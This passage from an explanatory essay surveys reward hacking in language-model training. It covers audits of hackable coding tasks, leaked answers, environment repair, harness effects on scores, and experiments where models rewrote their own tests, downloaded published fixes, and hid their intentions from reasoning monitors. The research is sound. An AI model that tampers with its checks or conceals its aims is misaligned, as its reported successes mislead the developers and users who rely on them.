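Occasional accurate checks may come too late to prevent a collapse when the trigger is strong. When Egashira and colleagues used an accurate checker on every tenth step, runs that had levelled off began to improve again. But preventing a collapse took an accurate check every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

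### Weak tests in real training sets

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked language models to write patches that would pass a task's tests without fixing the bug. A task counted as hackable if such a patch passed but behaved differently from the programmer's reference patch on some input. When Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the patches, 11 of 49 tasks (22.4%) from SWE-bench Verified were hackable. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average over three runs was 57.8%. In a sample from R2E-Gym, between 2 and 4 of 16 tasks were hackable.

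The SWE-bench figures probably overestimate how many tasks accept a wrong fix, since a patch can differ from the reference and still be valid. The shares fall to 8.2% and 21.8% if we count only differences on inputs that the bug report mentions. Rajan also showed the attackers part of the reference patch, which a model in training would not see. Without that part, the stronger attacker's rates were 32.0% for any difference and 10.2% for differences on inputs in the bug report. All 49 tasks came from two software projects.

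Rajan also cites an audit of 1,968 tasks in which agents work at a command line. Agents that attacked the tasks found 323 of them, or 16%, hackable. A language model judge confirmed the hacks, and people checked 49 of the environments.

An attacker that tries to cheat shows what a task permits, but not what models do when they try to solve it. Rajan measured both, on newer benchmarks and on public collections of passing attempts.

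| Set | Measure | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro V2 | hackable tasks | 23 of 100 | 23% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | hackable tasks | 9 of 112 | 8.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | hackable tasks | 2 of 62 | 3.2% |
| SWE-smith training data | wrong fixes among passing attempts | 60 of 873 | 6.9% |
| R2E-Gym training data | wrong fixes among passing attempts | 26 of 485 | 5.4% |
| Open-SWE-Traces | wrong fixes among passing attempts | 9 of 384 | 2.3% |
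| DeepSWE 1.1 leaderboard | wrong fixes among passing attempts | 12 of 1,344 | 0.9% |

Developers had kept each SWE-smith attempt because it passed the tests, and used it as an example for a model to imitate. Language models made the final decision about which patches were wrong, and no person checked their labels. In two reviews of the SWE-smith patches, 6.4% were judged wrong by both and 10.5% by at least one. These shares are far below the 71% in the opening example, but they are averages over tasks of varying difficulty. The share of passing patches that are wrong could be much higher on a hard task with few right attempts.

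Graders for other kinds of task can be weak in simpler ways. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) describe in *Avalon-M1* the faults they found while training a 120-billion-parameter model on 147 environments. They merged 305 fixes into 114 environment repositories. In 16 of these, an answer that ignored the task could earn much of the score. In one environment, reporting an error for every input earned 75% of the best honest attempt's score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended at exactly that score.

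If 93% of the test cases expect an error, a program that always reports one gets 93% under ordinary scoring. A common remedy was to take the pass rate on valid inputs and subtract the rate at which the program accepts invalid ones. This difference is again $J$. A program that always reports an error accepts no inputs, valid or invalid, so its $J$ is zero.

### Leaked answers and broken tasks

The most common fault that Zarov and colleagues found was leakage. In 60 environments, the feedback, error messages or other data that the agent received contained part of the answer or the grading criteria. In 14 environments, some of which may be among those 60, the agent could recover a solution from mounted files, the project's version history or the internet. SWE-rebench V2 revealed the names of hidden tests, and SWE-Gym's version history included the programmers' later fix. In a public set of MiMo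 coding tasks from the Chinese company Xiaomi, 519 of 2,698 still contained the finished implementation.

When one way of passing without doing the task was blocked, agents often used another. After the team removed later changes from the version history of one set of tasks, agents in 24 of 66 sessions downloaded the published fix from the internet. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others.

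A patch that an agent copies from the maintainers may be entirely correct. The passing grade is then accurate for the repository, and a user who only wants working software might be satisfied. But the grade is misleading as a training reward, because the agent learned where to find existing fixes instead of how to repair code, as the designer intended.

Broken tasks cause the opposite error, a failing grade that isn't the model's fault. Zarov and colleagues corrected faulty grading or impossible tasks in 34 environments. R2E-Gym included problems with no description, and 982 tasks in TMax-15K needed programs that were missing. Technical failures also ended sessions early in 49 environments. Recording these failures as zero penalizes the model, as in the watercolour project. Such failures can also be more common in some kinds of attempt than others. If long attempts run out of memory more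 often, for example, training will discourage them even when they are right.

Tests that are too strict may be as common as weak ones, at least among hard tasks. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions.

### Finding and repairing the faults

These audits contradict the claim that verification rules out reward hacking. Defenders of RLVR can argue more modestly that developers can find and repair a grader's faults and keep hacking rare.

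Some faults are easy to find before training. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) generated wrong answers and ran them through deliberately buggy checkers for arithmetic, tool calls and code. The arithmetic checker passed 83% of the wrong answers, the tool-call checker 87% and the code checker 56%, while stricter versions passed none. Requiring a marked final answer cut the arithmetic rate to 23%. These were toy checkers with known bugs, so the results show that such testing works, but not how common these bugs are. Ray also warns that stricter checks can reject right answers in other valid formats.

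Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes this kind of screening for a large training run. An agent attempts each coding task four times, and an auditing agent judges the attempts against the task description. If the auditor considers a passing attempt wrong, the tests may be too weak, and if it considers a failing attempt right, they may be too strict. For tasks with a reference patch, the tests also have to give the same results in eight reruns. Another agent then searches the environments for leaks and other exploits. The developers fix what it finds and repeat the search until it finds nothing.

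During training, confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts, and a grading agent gave them zero reward. This is good evidence that developers can control the shortcuts they know how to detect. But the grading agent looked for solutions that depended on leaked or outside answers, so we can learn little from the 2% figure about honest-looking patches that pass weak tests. It also isn't clear whether the 519 MiMo tasks with leaked implementations had gone through this screening.

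In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) repaired environments during training. Their 4-billion-parameter model first imitated 11,000 example attempts, 3,000 of which involved hacking. It then trained for 160 steps on 256 repositories with eight kinds of built-in weakness. When an attempt passed in a suspicious way, its reward stayed the same, but a second model proposed a repair to the environment. The software accepted the repair only if the task was unchanged, the exploit now failed and known good solutions still passed.

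Without any defence, 36.9% of all attempts were hacks, as were 66% of those in the last ten steps. With repairs, only 0.06% of all attempts were hacks, and the model solved 46.7% of held-out tasks at least once in eight attempts, compared with 21.7% without a defence.

Removing suspicious tasks left only 5 of the 256 in use, and hacking was worse than with no defence. Penalizing attempts whose written reasoning looked suspicious also failed, because the model learned to hide its intentions. But penalizing attempts based on evidence from running the code cut hacking to 0.14%, almost as low as with repair, and the model solved 38.3% of held-out tasks. Most of the reduction in hacking therefore came from good detection, while repair further improved the model's ability. The weaknesses were planted and the model had already seen examples of hacking, so neither 36.9% nor 0.06% is an estimate for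 ordinary training.

Repairing tests can introduce errors too. Rajan had a language model write new tests to block known exploits, but 61.9% of those that gave a clear result failed on the reference patch. Adding them would have replaced false positives with false negatives. In one run, a language model judge classified 7 of 8 hackable tasks as repaired, but running the new tests confirmed only one. Rajan got much better results by keeping only tests that the reference patch passed and the wrong patch failed. A longer search of the SWE-smith data found 324 wrong fixes, and 290 of them now have such a test.

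Each repair blocks a wrong patch that somebody has already found. Engineers spent 404 hours on the repairs that produced SWE-bench Pro V2, but 23 of the 100 tasks that Rajan sampled were still hackable in one or two tries.

The evidence supports keeping known kinds of hacking rare, but it doesn't yet show how much damage the remaining faults do to large agents. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and none trained agents to study the effect of faulty grading. A bad reward can also look good when tested on Qwen models. One of them improved by 21.4 percentage points on MATH-500 with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with accurate ones. Researchers disagree about the cause, but the model may have already seen the benchmark. When given the first 60% of each problem's text, it could reproduce the rest for more than half of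 the problems.

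## Where does the agent end and the environment begin?

In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. A robot's motors and sensors usually belong to the environment, because the learning program can only send them signals and read what comes back. The reward computation belongs there too. The agent's knowledge doesn't affect where the boundary falls. An agent can understand exactly how its reward works and still find it hard to earn, just as a person can understand exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it.

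Under this rule, the boundary can be drawn in more than one place. An exercise in the same chapter gives several ways to define a driver's actions: pressing the pedals and turning the wheel, twitching muscles, applying torque to the tires, or choosing where to go. Each definition puts the boundary in a different place, and it is settled only once someone has chosen the states, actions and rewards.

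Jiang (2019) points out in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* that a pre-processing step can count as part of the agent or part of the environment, and that the value function depends on which. Suppose some software shows a coding agent only the first 100 lines of any output. Two repositories print the same first 100 lines, but one also reports a second error on line 150. The agent works in both equally often, and passes the tests 60% of the time in one and 20% in the other. It behaves the same however the software is classified, but if the software counts as part of the environment, the agent is in a single state with a value of 0.40. If the software counts as part of the agent, the environment has delivered two different outputs, so there are two states, with values of 0.60 and 0.20.

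On the strictest reading of the rule, a language model in training controls only the text it writes. Its instructions, the output of its tools and its time limit belong to the environment. Three common set-ups are hard to fit to this reading, for different reasons.

### One prompt, one reply, one score

In the question about the sum of the primes below 20, the training program shows the model a prompt, the model writes a reply, and a verifier compares the reply with 77. The program then draws another question from the dataset, and the reply doesn't affect which one. *RAPID* (2025), which presents a training method for small language models, describes this as a one-step MDP, or contextual bandit. "Bandit" refers to the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler chooses among several machines with unknown payouts, and each pull is a separate decision. The context is what the gambler sees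 before choosing, which here is the prompt. RLHF on single replies has the same form.

The training objective is

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big]$$

where $D$ is the dataset of prompts, $y$ is a reply and $R$ is the reward function. Nothing in it describes how an action changes the world. Because no reward comes later, the action value of a whole reply is simply its expected reward, and the value of a prompt is the policy's average score on it. The confusion between rewards and values that troubles process reward models can't arise at this level.

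A bandit problem can still be hard. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ possible replies of 1,000 tokens, and the model has to find good ones with only a single number as feedback on each attempt.

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) counts each token in a single reply as an action. An episode can then have thousands of steps, but each step only adds the token the model has just chosen, so the model sees nothing new that it did not write. In agent training, tools and web pages also return information. When the agent working on the date bug searches the repository, the result can show where the function is, which the agent could not have learned by writing more text.

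If the model can use a calculator and sees the result before deciding what to write next, the primes question is no longer a bandit problem. Training on single chat replies is still a bandit problem because it stops before the user's next message, which would be the environment's response.

So in single-turn training, an "environment" is only a supply of prompts and a reward function. The word is still useful to engineers, because a common interface lets one training program handle both arithmetic questions and software repair. A count of environments is less informative, because it doesn't show whether a model ever had to deal with the consequences of an action. For example, none of Zeng and colleagues' 400 environments contains a world that responds to the model.

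### Two places for the harness

Responses from outside reach an agent through the harness, the software that passes the model its prompts, runs its tool calls and decides when an attempt ends. People who build agents disagree about whether the harness is part of the agent or part of the environment.

Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) puts it with the agent, in the formula "Agent = Model + Harness". The environment is then a separate object, such as a file system, that takes an action, changes its state and returns an observation. The glossary's writers add that definitions vary between frameworks. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of harnesses on medical tasks, has a more formal version. An agent is a pair $(m, h)$ of a model and a harness, and the harness is three procedures,

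$$h = (C_h, U_h, T_h)$$

which build the text the model sees, carry out its actions and update the state, and end the episode.

NVIDIA puts the harness in the environment, although its toolkit's name for the component that runs the attempt is the "Agent server".

For training, Sutton and Barto's rule supports NVIDIA's choice, because the model can't rewrite the harness, just as a robot's learning program can't rewire its motors. Hugging Face's choice makes more sense for a customer who installs a coding assistant, because the model and harness arrive together and act on the customer's files as one product. The rule allows both choices, since Sutton and Barto accept that the boundary can vary with the purpose.

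Some harnesses shorten a long history by having the model summarize it. This common feature doesn't clearly belong to either the agent or the environment. *MedicalHarness* counts the summarization calls as the harness's work, although the same model writes the summaries. A developer who trains the model has to decide whether those summaries are actions that deserve credit or part of the environment.

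### How much the harness changes the score

Whether the harness counts as part of the agent or the environment matters because the harness can greatly affect results. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that it often matters more than the model, at least on long tasks and among models of similar ability. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro, six leading models scored within 4.9 percentage points of one another in a standard harness. One of them, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 45.9% in that harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, a difference of 9.5 points. On a smaller benchmark, the score of OpenAI's o4-mini differed by nearly 48 points between two harnesses.

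These figures come from public leaderboards, and most such comparisons use one run per combination of model and harness. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, add the missing control by running the same model in the same harness again. Earlier work had found that ten runs of an unchanged set-up could differ by up to 6 points. Liu and Han also note that one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one, so some reported gaps reflect how well the harness was connected to the benchmark.

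Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses on tasks from SWE-bench Verified. On the 45 hardest tasks, repeating a run changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. Changing the harness also changed 13%, while changing the model changed 26%. No harness was best for every model. Liu and Han ran only four of the models on a set of 445 tasks. There, eight of the twelve comparisons between two harnesses on the same model ruled out a gap of more than 5 points.

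There were real exceptions, in both directions. With one Qwen model, the open-source harness OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the other two harnesses on the larger set. With a DeepSeek model, it was 14 points ahead of the minimal harness mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hard tasks. The Qwen deficit seems to come from a limit on the length of a single response. Claude Code prompted the model to continue when a response hit the limit, but OpenCode did not. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended at the limit, and 33 of them failed. Raising the limit on the affected tasks increased the passes from 86 to 99 out of 146, though this improvement could be due to chance ($p$ = 0.076).

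In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran three open-weight models in three harnesses on all 642 tasks of their repaired benchmark.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 0.9 points |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 points |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 points |

The choice of model explained 2.7% of the variation in outcomes, the choice of harness 0.3%, and particular pairings of the two another 0.4%. Zhang and colleagues had said that a crossed experiment of this kind could refute their thesis, but this one is not a conclusive refutation, because most of the variation between models comes from Inkling, which is clearly weaker than the other two. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 average 96.2% and 97.1%, and this 0.9-point gap is no larger than the gaps between harnesses for either model, so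 the harness can still decide which of the two comes first. These gaps are also within or near the noise of a single run, and a benchmark on which models pass over 95% of tasks leaves little room for larger ones.

Other kinds of task can be more sensitive to the choice of harness. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how consistently the same models rank across different harnesses, with higher values meaning more consistent rankings. The figure was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard and 0.151 on OnlineMind2Web, a benchmark of web tasks, but the second estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.577.

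Training a model in one harness makes it depend much more on that harness. In *Orchard* (2026), models solved 53.5% to 57.9% of tasks in the harness that had produced their training examples and 19.0% to 28.0% in another. *DCAS* (2026) compares four fine-tuned models of 30 to 32 billion parameters in four harnesses. Each did worse in at least one harness it had not been trained in. The models they were fine-tuned from varied less across harnesses.

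Training in several harnesses helps, though it may not remove the dependence. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) reports one model's success rates on a set of agent tasks after different kinds of training.

| Harnesses used in training | Score in ZeroClaw | Score in OpenClaw | Score in Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 11.4% | 12.2% |
| ZeroClaw | 46.0% | 14.7% | 16.8% |
| All three | 48.5% | 20.9% | 32.5% |

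Training in ZeroClaw alone added 13.5 points there but only 3.3 and 4.6 points in the other two harnesses. The last row shows that the model can do well in several harnesses at once, but not that it can do well in a new one, because it was trained in all three. One model in *DCAS* had learned from examples in many formats and still depended on the harness. Xiaomi now varies the harness during training as deliberately as it varies the tasks. Its researchers found production harnesses hard to take apart, so they built small ones whose parts they can recombine.

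Two laboratories can therefore train on the same folder for the date bug and still have different environments in the textbook sense. A success rate of 25% on the date bug measures the model and its harness together. The harness can also interfere with grading. In Dan and colleagues' comparison, two harnesses supplied a version of Node, a program for running JavaScript, that differed from the grader's. In 13 attempts the agent rebuilt a component with the harness's version, and the grader then crashed.

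Anyone who claims that two models trained or competed in "the same environment" should name the harness and its version, and anyone who reports a small gap between harnesses should also report a repeated run. Someone choosing a product wants to know how the model and harness perform together, while someone studying the model has to try it in more than one harness.

### A grader the agent can rewrite

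The textbook rule requires that the agent be unable to change how its reward is computed. A coding container doesn't guarantee this, because the grader is also a program and may run on the machine the agent has just used. Let $c$ be the code that the agent leaves behind and $g$ the test program, so that the reward is $g(c)$. If the agent can change $g$ as well as $c$, it can increase its reward by changing the test instead of writing better code.

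The mathematics still applies if we move the boundary so that the test files are part of the state. The reward function is then the number the training program produces when it runs whatever is in the test files, and the agent can't alter that function. An agent that rewrites the tests has found an excellent policy for this decision process, which the designer mistakenly believed was the task of repairing software.

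Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, deliberately created this situation. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini (4 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2 (3 billion), on medium and hard programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. A program earned a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing every test. In one version of the training, the models could also change the test code, although no prompt suggested doing so.

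Both models went through the same three phases in all five repetitions. In roughly the first ten steps, they tampered with the tests in many attempts, but most of those attempts earned no extra reward. The models then turned to solving the problems and rarely succeeded. After about step 25, they went back to tampering, which now succeeded and became their main approach.

On held-out problems where the models could still change the tests, the trained Phi model tampered with them in 99.9% of attempts and the Llama model in 78.9%. Wu and Tang also prevented the models from changing the tests to measure how well they could solve problems honestly.

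| Model | Access to the tests in training | Tampering when possible | LeetCode problems solved without access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | no | 2.5% | 15.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | yes | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.2 | no | 1.9% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3.2 | yes | 78.9% | 1.9% |

The Phi model that had learned to tamper retained some general skill. It scored 57.3% on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, compared with 68.2% for the one trained without access.

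According to Wu and Tang, the models return to tampering because reward for honest solutions is scarce. On easier problems, the Phi model kept finding solutions and never went back to tampering, but the weaker Llama model still did. When the researchers limited how many correct solutions could count in each step, both models went back sooner. GRPO's arithmetic fits this explanation, since it reinforces tampering most strongly on problems that the model can't solve. Suppose one attempt in a group of 16 tampers successfully and the other 15 compile but fail. The tampering attempt's scaled advantage is $\sqrt{15/1} \approx 3.9$. If eight of the others had solved the problem honestly, nine attempts would share the top reward and each would have an advantage of $\sqrt{7/9} \approx 0.9$.

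The set-up shows what can happen when the boundary fails, but gives little evidence of how often it fails in practice. Wu and Tang state that production systems don't typically give a model direct access to its evaluator, and that restricting permissions is simpler than the training method they propose, which penalizes attempts whose internal activity resembles shortcut-taking. That method cut tampering to 24.9% and 15.1%, still far more than in models that never had access.

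The harm may also extend beyond coding. Wu and Tang cite Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) for the finding that reward hacking can lead to emergent misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour well beyond the trick that earned the reward. Wu and Tang's own experiment measures tampering and coding ability, so it doesn't test that link.

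Less obvious gaps occur in working systems. The original SWE-Bench Pro ran its grader in the container that the agent had just used. It restored the test files first, but other changes to the machine could still affect the result. Dan and colleagues found attempts by three models that passed in the agent's container only because of changes outside the submitted patch. The revised benchmark copies the patch into a fresh container and grades it there, and those attempts fail. This restores the textbook's condition for most purposes, because the agent controls only the patch. A fresh container can't catch a deception inside the patch, so the team also audits the patches.

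A bug fix can be graded in a fresh container because the fix can be copied there as a patch. If the task is instead to cancel an order in a simulated shop, the grader has to inspect the shop as the agent left it. The grading program can still run on another machine, but the grade depends on the data it reads from the shop being accurate.

### Does the reward belong to the agent?

The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg has argued that reward belongs to the agent, whereas the discussion so far has placed it outside the agent and considered only how to keep it there. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), the last of whom also co-wrote the textbook, had earlier developed a version of Goldberg's idea in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*. They call the usual picture, in which reward comes from the outside world, "seriously misleading" as an account of animals. Food and water carry no numerical reward, so an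 animal's own brain produces the reward signal, for instance in its dopamine system.

They therefore divide the environment into an external environment, which is the world, and an internal environment, which is the part of the organism that produces the reward. The learner in the narrow sense still can't change its reward at will, so the boundary rule still holds. But the organism now carries the reward with it from one world to the next.

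This raises the question of what makes a reward function good, since it no longer defines success. Singh and colleagues use a separate fitness function $F$, which scores the agent's whole life. For a learning agent $A$ and a range of possible environments $E$, the best reward function is

$$r_A^* = \arg\max_{r}\ \mathbb{E}_{E}\big[F(h)\big]$$

where $h$ is the history that results when $A$ learns in $E$ with reward $r$.

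In their first experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It gained a point of fitness for every step on which it was not hungry. Drinking earned no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, and many of them produced fitter agents than any reward based on hunger alone. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty. The extra 0.04 was a penalty for thirst, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness. Much larger penalties made the agent drink so often that it ate too little.

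In a second experiment, food was inside boxes, and in one version it appeared only in the second half of the agent's life. The best reward function rewarded opening boxes from the start. Agents with that reward function spent the first half opening empty boxes, and could eat as soon as food appeared.

In these results, rewarding drinking and opening boxes, which are means to an end, worked better than rewarding the end. This conflicts with the textbook's advice to reward a chess program for winning and not for taking pieces. The reward encoded knowledge that held in every environment, so the agent had less to learn in its own. The advice still addresses a real risk, because a slightly wrong penalty for thirst made the agents perform worse. Singh and colleagues could find the right penalty because they could test thousands of candidates against a fitness function.

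The main reply is Mathewson's point that an external reward lets researchers compare agents by one standard. Mathewson also sees benefits in giving up the external reward, since whoever builds an environment no longer has to design one and the agent may find its own signal easier to interpret. A comparison does need a shared standard, but that standard doesn't have to be the reward used in training. Singh and colleagues used the same fitness measure to compare thousands of agents with different rewards. For the date bug, a laboratory can likewise add rewards for progress, as Setlur and colleagues did in mathematics, or penalties for long replies, and still compare the resulting models by whether the 40 tests pass.

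An older proposal keeps the two apart by name. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, a utility function scores the history of the world and is external to both the agent and the environment. If $f$ is the agent's way of acting and $E$ the environment, then

$$V(f, E) = U\big(\text{effects}(f, E)\big)$$

The environment determines what happens, and the utility $U$ determines how good it was. Together they form a "task environment". For the date bug, the environment is the repository and its container, and the hidden tests stand in for the utility. Suppose a second buyer kept the repository but replaced the tests with ones that also measure speed. Under these definitions, the task environment would change but the environment would stay the same. Sutton and Barto count the reward as part of the environment, so they would say that the environment had changed.
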